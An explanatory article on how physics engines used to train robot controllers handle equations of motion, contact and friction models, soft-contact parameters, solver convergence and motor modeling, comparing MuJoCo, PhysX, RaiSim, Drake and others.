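# How physics engines pass human modeling choices to robots trained in simulation

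## What does a physics engine compute, and what must people decide for it?

A physics engine, also called a simulator, is a program that advances the positions and velocities of simulated bodies in small time steps. Game studios use physics engines to make crates tumble and cars crash, and robotics laboratories use them to train robots. A walking machine or a robot hand practises inside the engine, sometimes for the equivalent of years, and engineers then copy the finished controller onto real hardware. This controller, called the policy, is in practice a neural network that maps the robot's observations to motor commands.

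Much of what a physics engine computes is classical mechanics. The rest depends on people's decisions about how friction works, how soft a surface is, how a motor responds, and how long a time step lasts. They often make these decisions to make the program faster or more stable. During training, the policy learns only from the resulting simulation.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, works by trial and error. The policy takes in the current observation, such as the joint angles of an arm and the position of a box, and outputs an action. The engine then computes where everything is a moment later. Researchers write a short program, the reward function, that turns this new state into a number, which is higher if the box has moved towards its target and lower if the arm wasted effort. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions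 followed by high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Real robots are too slow and break too easily for much of this. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) puts the need at days or years of simulated time, or billions of calls to the simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for robot hands. Among the papers that state how many copies of the simulation they run side by side, the median is 8,192. One method, which trains whole populations of policies, used 0.32 trillion steps in its largest run. Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that keeps the loop on a graphics processor, computes about 150,000 steps a second for the Shadow Hand, a humanlike robot hand. At that rate, a billion steps take under two hours, not counting the learning updates.

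In this loop, the physics step is the interval over which the engine moves the bodies, and the control step is the interval between the policy's actions. Isaac Gym's standard Shadow Hand task has a physics step of 1/120 of a second and a control step of 1/60 of a second, so the engine computes two physics steps for each action.

Once training starts, real-world measurements normally don't enter this loop. The reward depends on the state the engine computes, so a trick that works only because the simulated floor is too slippery earns as much reward as a skill that would work anywhere. Few reward functions include terms that discourage such tricks. Abuelsamen found that only three of 21 methods for turning an object in the hand included any measure of contact between the hand and the object in the reward, and none penalised the hand for sinking into the object.

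### The equation of motion

At every physics step the engine solves an equation of motion. In the notation of MuJoCo's *Computation*, the theory chapter of one engine's manual, it reads:

M·dv/dt + c = τ + Jᵀf

This is Newton's second law, mass times acceleration equals force, for a whole system of linked bodies. For example, an arm with one ball joint and four hinges might push a loose box across a floor. The ball joint can turn about three axes, each hinge can turn about one, and the box can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. The system therefore has thirteen degrees of freedom, so v is a list of thirteen numbers and M is a thirteen-by-thirteen table.

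| Symbol | Meaning | For the arm and the box |
|---|---|---|
| v and dv/dt | Velocity and acceleration | How fast each joint turns and the box moves, and how quickly that changes |
| M | Inertia | The mass of the box, and the arm's resistance to acceleration in its current pose |
| c | Bias force: gravity, Coriolis and centrifugal effects | The weight of both, and the pull of a swinging forearm on the upper arm |
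| τ | Applied force: motors, springs, dampers, outside pushes | The torque at the arm's joints |
| f | Constraint force, above all at contacts | The floor holding the box up and rubbing against it, the hand pressing on its side |
| Jᵀ | Transposed Jacobian, which converts contact forces into joint forces | How a push on the fingertip loads every joint of the arm |

Solving for the acceleration gives dv/dt = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c). In the simplest common scheme, the engine multiplies this acceleration by the time step, adds the result to the velocity, and then uses the new velocity to move the bodies.

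Well-established algorithms compute M and c from the masses, the dimensions and the current pose. Le Lidec and colleagues report that such algorithms find the acceleration of a freely moving humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds. Somebody still has to weigh the parts or copy their masses from a design file.

MuJoCo's developers call computing the contact force f "the hard part". An arm that swings freely follows one smooth law, but the law changes when the hand touches the box, and again when the box starts to slide. The position of a rigid box also does not determine how hard it presses on a rigid floor, since that depends on whatever else is pushing it down. If the box stands on four corners, rigid-body mechanics does not determine how the corners share the weight, because several sets of forces produce the same motion. Every engine therefore needs a contact model, a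 rule that gives the forces between two touching bodies, and engines use different ones. The MuJoCo developers describe their own rule and its main rival as "different approximations to physical reality".

The other open term is τ. Many policies do not output torques. They output a target angle for each joint, and a rule called PD position control (for proportional-derivative) turns the target into a torque:

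torque = kp × (target angle − current angle) − kd × joint velocity

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that slows the joint down. Suppose kp is 20 newton-metres per radian and kd is 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. A motionless joint 0.1 radian short of its target gets a torque of 2 newton-metres. If the joint is already turning towards the target at one radian per second, the torque is 1.5 newton-metres. MuJoCo's general actuator law adds a constant to multiples of the command, the position and the velocity. PD control is the special case in which the constant is zero and the multipliers are kp, −kp and −kd, respectively.

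A simulated joint can receive exactly the torque its controller commands, with no delay, but a real motor has gears, friction and a limited supply of current. Whoever builds the simulation decides how much of this to include.

### Three kinds of choice

Pushing the box is enough to show every kind of decision involved.

A structural choice is a decision about the form of a law. By Coulomb's law of friction, the floor can resist a sideways push with at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the box and floor together. The forces this allows in all directions fill a shape called the friction cone. Cones are awkward to compute with, so some engines use a flat-sided friction pyramid instead. The engine Genesis World uses a pyramid with four edges, and its *Rigid constraint model* acknowledges that this makes friction mildly dependent on direction. An ordinary floor resists equally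 in every direction, but with this pyramid and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the floor under a 2-kilogram box can resist with 9.8 newtons in the directions of the edges and only 6.9 newtons halfway between them.

Representing an object's shape can also involve a structural choice. MuJoCo's collision detection accepts only convex meshes, which have no hollows. When other software passes it a non-convex mesh, as in the integration described in Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the mesh is replaced by its convex hull. An open-topped crate modelled as one mesh therefore becomes a solid block. This makes no difference to a robot that pushes the crate from the side, but it prevents a robot from hooking a finger over the rim. Newton users can avoid the problem by switching to Newton's own collision detection, if they know about it.

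A parameter choice sets a number inside a law, such as the box's mass, edge lengths or friction coefficient. Softness is also a parameter in engines with soft contact, where bodies overlap slightly and the engine pushes them apart over time. In Genesis World, the shortest time for correcting an overlap is 0.01 seconds by default. In Newton's link to MuJoCo, a user who leaves stiffness or damping at zero gets a time constant of 0.02 seconds. Such settings determine how deep the box rests in the ground, a point Abuelsamen makes about stiffness, but neither default was measured from this box on this floor.

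Numerical choices determine how the computer solves the equations. With a time step of 1/120 of a second, a box moving down at half a metre per second travels 4 millimetres between computations, so the engine may first register contact when the box is already inside the floor. A step of 1/1000 of a second reduces that distance to half a millimetre but requires about eight times as many steps. The number of solver iterations also involves a compromise between accuracy and computation. The engine refines its estimate of the contact forces in rounds and stops at a limit, by default 50 rounds in Genesis World, even if the estimate has not settled. MuJoCo's developers report that ten rounds of one common method are enough for typical robots, though harder problems exist.

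These settings can determine whether a simulated hand keeps hold of an object. In a benchmark that Abuelsamen recounts, Erez and colleagues closed a simulated arm and hand around a capsule in four engines and looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held it. That limit varied by a factor of 500 between engines, from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, and was highest in MuJoCo. The ranking deserves caution because Erez's team wrote MuJoCo, used only simple shapes, and left open whether better tuning would have helped the game engines. Regardless of the ranking, the benchmark shows that the grasp depends on the time step.

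Researchers inherit many of these decisions from other people. Newton takes each solver setting for MuJoCo from the user's code if the user supplied a value there. Otherwise it uses the model's stored setting, which typically comes from an imported robot or scene file, and if there is none, it uses the engine developers' default. These defaults can change between versions. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.8.0 switched on by default an option that returns several contact points when convex shapes collide, and users who want the old behaviour must now turn it off. Publications seldom record such details. Abuelsamen found no engine paper that states a default physics step, and the Isaac Lab paper gives no physics step or iteration count for any task.

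### Who makes the engines

PhysX and Bullet originated in games, where motion has to look right at sixty frames a second but the distance an object slides doesn't have to be accurate. NVIDIA acquired PhysX in 2008 when it bought Ageia, which sold the engine to game developers. PhysX is now the default engine of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning. According to the paper *Isaac Lab*, the framework adds actuator models, simulated sensors and tools for domain randomization (training across many versions of the simulation). SAPIEN, a simulation environment from university researchers, also uses PhysX. Erwin Coumans started Bullet as an open-source library. Robotics researchers have used it too, but Le Lidec and colleagues still class it as an engine mainly for graphics.

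MuJoCo came out of control research by Emanuel Todorov and colleagues. Its manual lists designing controllers automatically by numerical optimization among its purposes, and the developers wanted a contact model that an optimizer could work with. DeepMind bought the engine in October 2021, according to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo*, and it became open source in May 2022, according to The Robot Report. The latest version in the changelog is 3.11.0, from July 2026, but NVIDIA's *Release notes* for the simulator Isaac Sim 6.2.0 already list 3.12.0.

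Drake and RaiSim began in robotics. Drake started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Toyota Research Institute now develops it, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues created RaiSim at ETH Zurich. Le Lidec and colleagues credit RaiSim as one of the first simulators to train policies that worked on real four-legged robots. Its source code is closed, so they had to rebuild its contact solver to study it.

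The newest engines are designed for graphics processors. Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed Newton for robotics and placed it under the Linux Foundation in September 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). Newton is a framework for several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which was officially released in February 2026. Genesis World grew out of a collaboration of university laboratories that published its first version in December 2024. It solves contacts the same way as MuJoCo.

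Abuelsamen concludes that a simulator's name no longer identifies its physics, and he asks authors to report the solver as well. Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* shows version 3.0 users how to switch between PhysX, the stable default, and Newton, which is still in beta, with one line of configuration. Isaac Sim 6.2.0 also includes Newton 1.6.1 but keeps PhysX as its default. Two papers can therefore both report "Isaac Lab" but use different contact models.

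### From the simulation to the robot

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real robot. Zero-shot transfer means running a policy on real hardware, or in a new engine, without further training. It can succeed with little sensory information. In one case from Abuelsamen's survey, a policy that Yin and colleagues trained to rotate objects using 16 on-off touch sensors and no camera ran zero-shot on a real hand. Success can also depend on the quality of the simulation. In the survey's only experiment linking a measured error in the simulated dynamics to success on hardware, the best-fitted model led to 8 successful grasps in 10 attempts and the worst-fitted to none in 10. Although each model had only ten attempts, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

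Some modeling choices hardly matter for some tasks. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot walking under different contact models, its speed on flat ground was almost the same with each, and some of the models diverged only on rough, slippery terrain. The robot's controller continually replanned its motion, which compensates for errors, so the result does not directly apply to learned policies.

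Successful transfer to a real robot doesn't show what the policy has learned. Suppose a policy learned to push a box in the directions where a four-edged friction pyramid resists least. On a real floor, it might still deliver the box, but by a detour that helped only in simulation. Part of what it learned would hold for boxes in general, for instance that they slide once the push exceeds a limit, and part would hold only for the four-edged pyramid. Counting delivered boxes can't show which parts of the skill come from mechanics and which come from the decisions of the people who built and configured the engine.

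## How does an engine decide what happens when two bodies touch?

A floor holds up a box because atoms repel one another at very short range, and it resists a sideways push on the box because tiny bumps on the two surfaces adhere, bend and interlock. Nobody can compute these interactions for a whole robot. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) calls the contact models used in robotics phenomenological, meaning that they imitate the effects of contact without modeling the mechanism. The two effects that matter are that solid bodies don't pass through each other and that sliding uses up energy.

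Most robotics engines start from the same three laws for perfectly rigid bodies that touch at points. Finding forces that satisfy all three is slow and sometimes fails, so most developers relax one or two of them. Which laws they relax affects whether a sliding box veers sideways, hovers above the floor or slides too far.

### Three idealized laws

The contact force has a normal part, fₙ, which pushes the bodies apart, and a tangential part, fₜ, which is friction. The relative velocity at the end of the time step splits the same way into vₙ, positive when the bodies separate, and vₜ, the sliding velocity.

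The Signorini condition covers the normal direction:

fₙ ≥ 0,  vₙ ≥ 0,  fₙ × vₙ = 0

The floor can push but never pull, touching surfaces can't move into each other, and at least one of the normal force and the separation velocity vₙ is zero. When a 2-kilogram box rests on the floor, the normal force is 19.6 newtons and the separation velocity is zero. Once a hand lifts the box, the velocity is positive and the force is zero. For bodies that aren't touching yet, the engine adds the gap divided by the time step to vₙ, so a force appears only if the gap would otherwise close within the step.

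Coulomb's law limits friction:

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μ fₙ

Here μ is the friction coefficient. This inequality describes the friction cone, but it doesn't determine the friction force's direction or size. A sliding box could satisfy it with friction pointing sideways, or with no friction at all.

The maximum dissipation principle, which Jean-Jacques Moreau formulated, settles the matter. Of all the friction forces in the cone, a sliding contact produces the one that removes energy fastest. With a round cone, that force has full strength and points straight against the motion:

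fₜ = −μ fₙ vₜ / ‖vₜ‖

Under these laws, each contact point sticks, slides or separates.

### Why the laws are hard to solve together

The engine can't look up which of these outcomes applies, because the outcome depends on the velocity at the end of the step, and that velocity depends on the forces the engine is trying to find. The relation between them is

v = v_free + G f Δt

where v_free is the velocity the contact points would have without contact forces and Δt is the time step. The table of numbers G, which specialists call the Delassus matrix, combines the inertia M and the Jacobian J from the equation of motion: G = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ. It gives the effect of a push at each contact on the velocity at every contact. Pushing up on one corner of a box, for instance, also moves the other corners. With three possible outcomes per point, a box on four corners has 81 combinations, and a scene with twelve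 contact points has 531,441.

Engineers like convex problems because, as in a bowl, going downhill from anywhere leads to the lowest point. Contact is a convex problem until friction is added. Beker and colleagues show why by splitting the exact problem with friction into two convex ones. The first finds the normal forces, given the friction. The second finds the friction, given the normal forces and the directions of sliding. Each is easy to solve, but each needs the other's answer as its input. When a robot leans on a slipping foot, for example, friction at the heel changes the load on the toe, which changes the toe's friction limit, and the toe's friction then changes the load on the heel.

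MuJoCo's developers describe the exact problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows only moderately with the number of contacts. They add that this concerns the worst case, so quick solutions may still be common in practice.

The answer may not be unique either. A box's weight can be split among its corners in more than one way, and the friction forces at those corners can pull against each other without moving the box. Le Lidec and colleagues dragged a simulated cube with a slowly growing force. Before the cube moved, the solvers that treat one contact at a time produced sideways forces that stretched it. These forces cancelled out, so the cube's motion was right, but a simulated force sensor under one corner could give a reading that no real sensor would. A policy that observes contact forces would then learn from values that are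 an arbitrary product of the solver.

### Flattening the friction cone

The oldest common compromise replaces Coulomb's round cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. The laws then become a linear complementarity problem (LCP), for which algorithms have existed since the 1960s. This formulation keeps the Signorini condition but makes the direction of friction inexact.

The size of the error depends on how the pyramid fits the cone. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the normal force is 100 newtons. The cone then allows up to 50 newtons of friction in every direction. The pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe encloses the cone because it limits friction to 50 newtons along each of two axes separately. Friction can reach both limits at once, which gives 70.7 newtons along the diagonal. MuJoCo's default pyramid lies inside the cone and allows 50 newtons along the axes but only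 35.4 newtons along the diagonal. Two engines with the same friction coefficient can therefore have diagonal friction limits that differ by a factor of two.

| Direction of the push | Round cone | Pyramid around the cone | Pyramid inside the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along an axis | 50 N | 50 N | 50 N |
| Along the diagonal | 50 N | 70.7 N | 35.4 N |

A pyramid also turns the friction force away from the line of motion, because the most dissipative force now lies at a corner. If the same body slides 20 degrees away from an axis, the outer pyramid gives the full 50 newtons of friction along both axes, which adds up to 70.7 newtons at 25 degrees to the line of motion. Both velocity components shrink at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first and the body ends up sliding along the nearer axis. With the inner pyramid, friction at first acts only along the nearer axis. The body slows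 in that direction until both components are equal, then slides along the diagonal. In both cases the path bends towards the direction in which friction is weakest.

Le Lidec and colleagues saw such a drift when they pushed a simulated cube across a flat floor and let friction stop it. A real cube that isn't spinning would slide in a straight line, but with the pyramid, the simulated cube picked up sideways velocity. Giving the pyramid more sides reduces the error but takes more computation.

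Of the engines usually placed in this group, PhysX is the most important for robot learning. Beker and colleagues list PhysX and NVIDIA's Isaac simulators as solving the LCP with an iterative method, either projected Gauss-Seidel or its variant, temporal Gauss-Seidel. But they warn that every simulator has its own heavily customized contact code and that their list gives only the nearest textbook match. Their list therefore doesn't establish that a robot in Isaac Lab would encounter the 70.7 newtons in the example. MuJoCo's developers complain that many popular engines use "poorly-documented shortcuts" to solve LCPs, which makes the resulting equations of motion hard to determine.

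### Letting sliding bodies lift off

The contact models in MuJoCo and Drake can instead keep the round cone and make the problem convex by relaxing the Signorini condition. Researchers call the hard-contact form of this approach the cone complementarity problem.

The three exact laws can be combined into one condition. The contact force must lie in the friction cone and be perpendicular to a corrected velocity, which must lie in a matching second cone. The correction, named after the mechanics researcher Géry de Saxcé, adds μ‖vₜ‖ to the normal velocity. This term makes the problem non-convex, and the convex model leaves it out.

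The consequence takes two lines to derive. Without the correction, the force must be perpendicular to the actual velocity:

fₙ vₙ + fₜ · vₜ = 0

In sliding, friction has full strength and opposes the motion, so fₜ · vₜ equals −μ fₙ‖vₜ‖. Dividing by fₙ gives

vₙ = μ‖vₜ‖

A body can then slide only if it also rises. At 1 metre per second and a friction coefficient of 0.5, it leaves the floor at half a metre per second. After one step of 2 milliseconds it is 1 millimetre up. There the gap divided by the time step already equals μ‖vₜ‖, so the body needs no further upward velocity, and it glides along at that height while the floor goes on pushing and rubbing. The height is

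time step × friction coefficient × sliding speed

With a step of 1/120 of a second, the same body would float about 4 millimetres high. In an engine with soft contact, the stiffness and damping settings also affect the result.

The convex model also produces errors in energy. With a normal force of 100 newtons, friction in the first sliding step removes energy at 50 watts, and the normal force returns it at the same rate as upward motion. When Le Lidec and colleagues repeated the sliding-cube test with this model, the cube bounced, and its energy clearly differed from the curve they had calculated by hand.

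They also measured the effect of the time step by dragging a 1-kilogram cube, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, using a force that grew from 0 to 20 newtons over one second. The gap between the convex model's path and a reference path from the exact laws grew in proportion to the time step. Under Coulomb's law, the cube reaches about 6.5 metres per second, and at that speed a 1-millisecond step produces a float of 2.6 millimetres. Few robots slide anything that fast, and the team acknowledges choosing high speeds for illustration. If a cup slipped in a gripper at 5 centimetres per second, the float would be only hundredths of a millimetre. The error is tiny in slow manipulation and matters most for skidding feet and struck objects.

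### RaiSim's rule and the full problem

RaiSim's developers adopted a contact rule that stops sliding bodies from rising. For each contact, the engine first tests whether the point separates or sticks. If neither fits, it treats the point as sliding and considers only forces that leave it with zero normal velocity. These forces form an ellipse on the surface of the friction cone, and the engine finds the best one with a one-dimensional search.

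RaiSim's rule restores the Signorini condition and keeps the round cone, but it violates the maximum dissipation principle. The friction force no longer points exactly against the motion when a push along the surface also changes how fast the contact point moves into or out of the surface. A slanted robot leg generally has this coupling, since a sideways force on the foot also turns the leg. In the sliding-cube test, RaiSim's rule came closer to the hand-calculated energy curve than the convex model did, but it removed too little energy, and the dragged cube slid faster than it should have. The tests for sticking and sliding are also guesses, because they use current estimates of the forces at the other contacts, and a wrong guess can keep the algorithm from reaching a solution.

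Solving the full problem, called the nonlinear complementarity problem, keeps all three laws. In the sliding-cube test, only this formulation closely matched the hand calculation. However, no method is guaranteed to find a solution in general. One approach alternates between the normal-force and friction problems. Le Lidec and colleagues report that it usually settles within about five rounds but takes more computation than other methods. Beker and colleagues recommend another approach as a general recipe. It starts with a guess of the sliding velocities, computes the de Saxcé correction from them, solves the resulting convex problem, and uses the new velocities to compute the next correction. If the values stop changing, all three laws hold. The convex model is equivalent to setting the correction to zero and solving once.

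The next table follows Le Lidec and colleagues' classification of the laws, with engines from Beker and colleagues' list.

| Formulation | No force while separating (Signorini) | Round friction cone (Coulomb) | Maximum dissipation | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity problem | Kept | Given up | Given up | PhysX, ODE, one of Bullet's solvers |
| Convex cone problem | Given up | Kept | Kept | MuJoCo, Drake, Chrono |
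| RaiSim's rule | Kept | Kept | Given up | RaiSim |
| Nonlinear complementarity problem | Kept | Kept | Kept | Siconos, Dojo, Simple, Kamino |

Beker and colleagues' list conflicts with what Le Lidec and colleagues found about RaiSim. The list puts RaiSim with the engines that solve the full problem, but Beker and colleagues explain in their text that it replaces the maximum dissipation principle, as Le Lidec and colleagues found. MuJoCo also fits its row only loosely. Its regularization, the added softness described below, also weakens Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation, and the engine uses the round cone only if the user selects it instead of the default pyramid.

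All these test results come from one software library, in which Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the solvers so that differences in collision detection or programming style wouldn't distort the comparison. The tests therefore measure the contact formulations themselves, and a commercial or open-source engine that shares a formulation's name may do better or worse.

### When the solver stops too early

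An engine can use the right contact laws and still produce the wrong motion if its solver fails to converge. In the stacked-mass test, Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. Every solver that works on one contact at a time, including the one for the full problem, reached the limit of 10,000 iterations without converging, and the cubes moved unrealistically. Methods that treat all contacts together succeeded, even with the less exact convex model.

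In each round, a contact-by-contact solver first finds the force under the light cube, assuming the force on top of it is correct, and then finds the force on top, assuming the one underneath is correct. If there is one contact per surface and both forces start at zero, each round adds only about the weight of the light cube, 0.0098 newtons. After 10,000 rounds, the floor supports 98 of the 9,810 newtons it should. If the heavy cube has only ten times the mass of the light one, fifty rounds bring the error below one percent.

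A mass ratio of a million to one is extreme, and Le Lidec and colleagues found that accuracy improved as the masses became more equal. But robots press light objects with heavy arms, and according to Beker and colleagues, nearly redundant contacts and unfavourable lever arms cause the same slow convergence even when the masses are similar.

Contact-by-contact solvers remain popular because each round takes little computation. Le Lidec and colleagues timed the methods on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both pushed while standing, and on a ball dropped into a robot hand. When every step started from scratch, the contact-by-contact solvers were faster than the methods that use second derivatives. Starting from the previous step's forces, as engines normally do, narrowed the gap considerably. The contact-by-contact solvers reached moderate accuracy quickly, but in the complex scenes they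 stopped improving before reaching high accuracy.

Errors can also arise before the solver runs, when the engine places contact points between meshes, and the contact law can't correct a misplaced point. Beker and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kenny Erleben of eight methods for placing these points, none of which was right in every test.

An engine also has to deal with bodies that already overlap. Removing a 4-millimetre overlap within one step of 1/120 of a second requires pushing the bodies apart at 0.48 metres per second, which can make objects jitter. ODE and Bullet therefore let the user choose what fraction of the overlap to remove per step. With a fraction of one half, a 4-millimetre overlap shrinks to 2 millimetres after one step and 1 millimetre after the next. Beker and colleagues describe the design of this correction as a matter of engineering, motivated by practical needs and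 justified empirically.

### Inside MuJoCo's soft contact

MuJoCo builds the correction into the contact force itself. For each contact, the engine computes two accelerations. The free acceleration, a_free, is what the contact point would do without contact forces. The reference acceleration, a_ref, is what a virtual spring and damper would make it do:

a_ref = k × overlap − b × separation velocity

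The stiffness k pushes the bodies apart and the damping b slows them down. The actual acceleration is then a mixture of the two:

a = d × a_ref + (1 − d) × a_free

The weight d, which MuJoCo's developers call the impedance, lies between 0 and 1. When d is near 1 the contact is almost hard, and when it is near 0 the contact has almost no effect. The formula is exact only for a contact that doesn't interact with others, but it shows how the settings work.

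Users control the mixture through two groups of parameters. The first, solref, normally gives a time constant and a damping ratio, from which the engine computes k and b. The second, solimp, gives the impedance and can make it change with the depth of the overlap. From the impedance the engine computes the regularizer R, a positive number for each direction of contact force:

R = (1 − d)/d × Â

 is an estimate of how easily the contact point accelerates under a force, in other words of its inverse inertia. The solver adds R to the diagonal of G. This gives the bowl a single lowest point, so the contact forces are unique even for a box on four corners. To save time, MuJoCo by default estimates  once, with the robot in its initial pose. Its developers describe the resulting errors as usually modest, but for a long arm far from that pose they can be significant. In severe cases R comes close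 to zero and the simulation blows up. An optional setting computes the exact value at every step.

These formulas give the depth to which a resting body sinks. At rest the acceleration and velocity are zero, so the spring must balance the share of gravity that the mixture lets through. For a critically damped contact, one that returns as fast as possible without oscillating, d × k equals one over the square of the time constant. Hence

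overlap = (1 − d) × g × (time constant)²

Newton's link to MuJoCo sets a default time constant of 0.02 seconds. With that value and an impedance of 0.9, a body on a single contact point sinks 0.39 millimetres. Raising the impedance to 0.95 halves the depth to 0.20 millimetres, and halving the time constant cuts the depth to a quarter. These depths are negligible for a robot's foot, but they exceed the thickness of a sheet of paper held in a robot's hand.

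Softness also affects friction. There is no sideways overlap for a spring to correct, so the reference acceleration contains only damping, which can slow a body but can't hold it still. Suppose a hand pushes a 2-kilogram box sideways with 4 newtons, well below the 9.8 newtons that friction could resist. Under Coulomb's law, the box would stay in place. With the same settings and a single contact point, the formulas predict that it creeps steadily at 2 millimetres per second, or 12 centimetres in a minute.

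MuJoCo has two main remedies for the creep. The first, a setting called impratio, makes friction harder than the normal contact when the round cone is used. Raising it from 1 to 10 divides the frictional part of R by ten and slows the creep accordingly, without changing the friction coefficient. The second, a pass called NoSlip, computes the friction forces again with R set to zero. MuJoCo's developers call it an ad hoc correction that can occasionally make scenes with many contacts unstable.

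The friction settings also include two structural choices. The first is the shape of the friction cone. A pyramid with more and more sides approaches the round cone in hard contact, but not in MuJoCo's soft contact, because R also lets forces build up differently near the edges. In earlier versions, this made fine grasping difficult with the pyramid. The second choice, condim, determines which motions friction resists. Under Coulomb's law, a single point of contact doesn't resist twisting, so an object pinched between two fingertips can swivel freely. With condim set to 4, the contact also resists twisting, as a soft fingertip does, which the developers say can make simulated grasps much more stable. Setting condim to 6 adds resistance to rolling.

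### The dispute over softness

Le Lidec and colleagues object to R. They argue that compliance, the amount a contact gives under a force, should be a property of the materials. MuJoCo instead makes it a fraction of the diagonal of G, which depends on the masses and shapes of the bodies. They say this choice "has no physical justification" and serves only to make the problem easier to solve. To show its effects, they simulated a sideways push on a standing four-legged robot, varying the compliance at its feet. When the compliance also acted sideways, dry friction disappeared, and the feet oscillated when they should have stayed still.

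MuJoCo's developers acknowledge in their documentation that the normal force and the separation velocity can both be positive, that friction may not be maximally dissipative, and that a body can begin to slip only by moving a little in the normal direction. But they dispute the use of hard contact as the standard of comparison. They reply that hard contact is itself an approximation, because every real material deforms, and that designers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. They argue that an object that has sunk slightly into a soft surface should rise a little when something pushes it sideways, so a departure from the Signorini condition makes the simulation of soft materials more realistic.

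The developers also have practical reasons for making contact soft. If a robot pushes against a perfectly rigid wall without moving, you can't tell from its motion how hard it is pushing. With soft contact, the force can be calculated from the motion, which helps programs that plan movements or fit a simulation to recorded data. Plain springs and dampers would allow this too, but the developers consider them too unstable.

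The reply is convincing about softness in general, but much less so about the particular softness in MuJoCo. The formula for the overlap doesn't include the body's mass, which the documentation presents as a consequence of how the parameters work. A 2-kilogram box and a 200-kilogram box of the same shape therefore sink equally far into the same floor. With the settings above, the floor has a stiffness of about 50,000 newtons per metre under the light box and 5 million under the heavy one. A real rubber mat doesn't become a hundred times stiffer under a heavier box. A user can tune the settings until one object behaves correctly, but those settings don't describe the mat. Le Lidec and colleagues credit Drake, which uses a closely related convex model, with a more physical way of setting R.

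The lift of a sliding body has a similar weakness as a model of soft material, because in the hard-contact version of the convex model its height depends on the time step, which isn't a property of any material. MuJoCo's developers also describe a feature of real softness that their model leaves out. If a finger presses into foam, withdraws quickly and presses again, the foam hasn't yet recovered by the second push. MuJoCo treats every surface as fully recovered before each new contact.

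The critics' evidence is also limited. They scored each formulation by how well it satisfied the three ideal laws, so the full problem was bound to do best if its solver worked. They regard those laws as hypothetical but generally well tested, and arguably better than the relaxed versions. That is reasonable, but a test with a cube on a mathematically rigid floor can't show which model comes closer to a rubber foot on carpet. That would take measurements of real contacts. The critics also have a stake in the full problem, since Justin Carpentier, a co-author of both the comparison and the 2026 tutorial, helped develop the method that the simulator Simple uses to solve it.

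Beker and colleagues recommend different contact models for different tasks. They note two artifacts of the regularized convex models: sliding contacts lift off and sticking contacts creep. They still call these models the default choice for reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations must run quickly without failing, because a unique solution always exists and a few iterations find it. For grasping and for turning objects in the hand, which depend on static friction, they recommend the exact laws. Both recommendations apply to training a robot hand by reinforcement learning. Kamino, which solves the full problem for many simulations at once on a graphics processor, is an attempt to satisfy both.

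MuJoCo normally computes forces and accelerations as if time were continuous and then takes a step. In September 2026, its developers added an optional integrator, called discrete, that changes how the engine handles stiff contacts. It solves for the contact forces and the step together and evaluates each contact's spring and damper at the end of the step, so contacts remain stable for any solref setting and any time step.

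This stability comes with changes to the simulated material. If a user asks for a critically damped contact with a time constant of 1 millisecond but uses a step of 2 milliseconds, the integrator by default substitutes the stiffest spring that the step can handle without a rebound. It also adds damping, which grows with the ratio of the time step to the time constant. A researcher who lengthens the step to speed up training may therefore also change how the floor responds to the robot, without any instability to reveal the change. The developers say the integrator is under active development and may change.

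## What do simulators assume about a robot's motors and joints?

In the equation of motion, the contact model supplies the force f and the robot's motors supply the torque τ. An ideal simulated motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and at any joint speed.

The electrical part of a modern drive follows commands closely. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) tested a hip motor from Tytan, a 52-kilogram four-legged robot developed at ETH Zurich. The motor followed commands almost perfectly up to 25 hertz, the fastest oscillation that a policy acting 50 times a second can produce. The larger errors come from the gears, friction, communication delays, the limited power supply and the software inside the drive.

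### The terms of a real joint

Bjelonic and colleagues describe a single joint with an equation that covers most of these effects. With kp and kd for the gains of the PD controller, it reads:

I q̈ + d q̇ = limit[kp (target − q + b) − kd q̇ + τ_comp] + τ_f

Here q is the joint angle, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. The inertia I includes the armature, which is the inertia that the motor's spinning rotor adds to the joint. The offset b corrects a joint sensor whose zero is slightly wrong. For an ideal motor, the equation would have only the kp and kd terms on the right and no drag on the left.

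The viscous damping d produces drag that grows with speed. On ANYmal, a commercial four-legged robot with high gear ratios, the fitted damping is about 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian, roughly eight times the controller's kd of 0.6. A joint turning at 2 radians per second therefore loses about 10 newton-metres to drag, out of a maximum torque of 89.

Dry friction, τ_f, opposes motion with the same strength at any speed, and it can hold a joint still. Suppose the friction is 0.03 newton-metres and kp is 0.6 newton-metres per radian, which are realistic values for a small servo. With no other load, the joint can come to rest 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, short of its target, because the controller's torque is then too weak to move it. A simulated joint without friction would keep moving toward the target.

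The maximum torque a motor can produce falls at high speed, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its power supply and reduces the current that can flow. The battery imposes a further limit. In simulation, Bjelonic and colleagues' ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second, but the real robot peaked near 3 because its battery could supply no more than 32 amperes.

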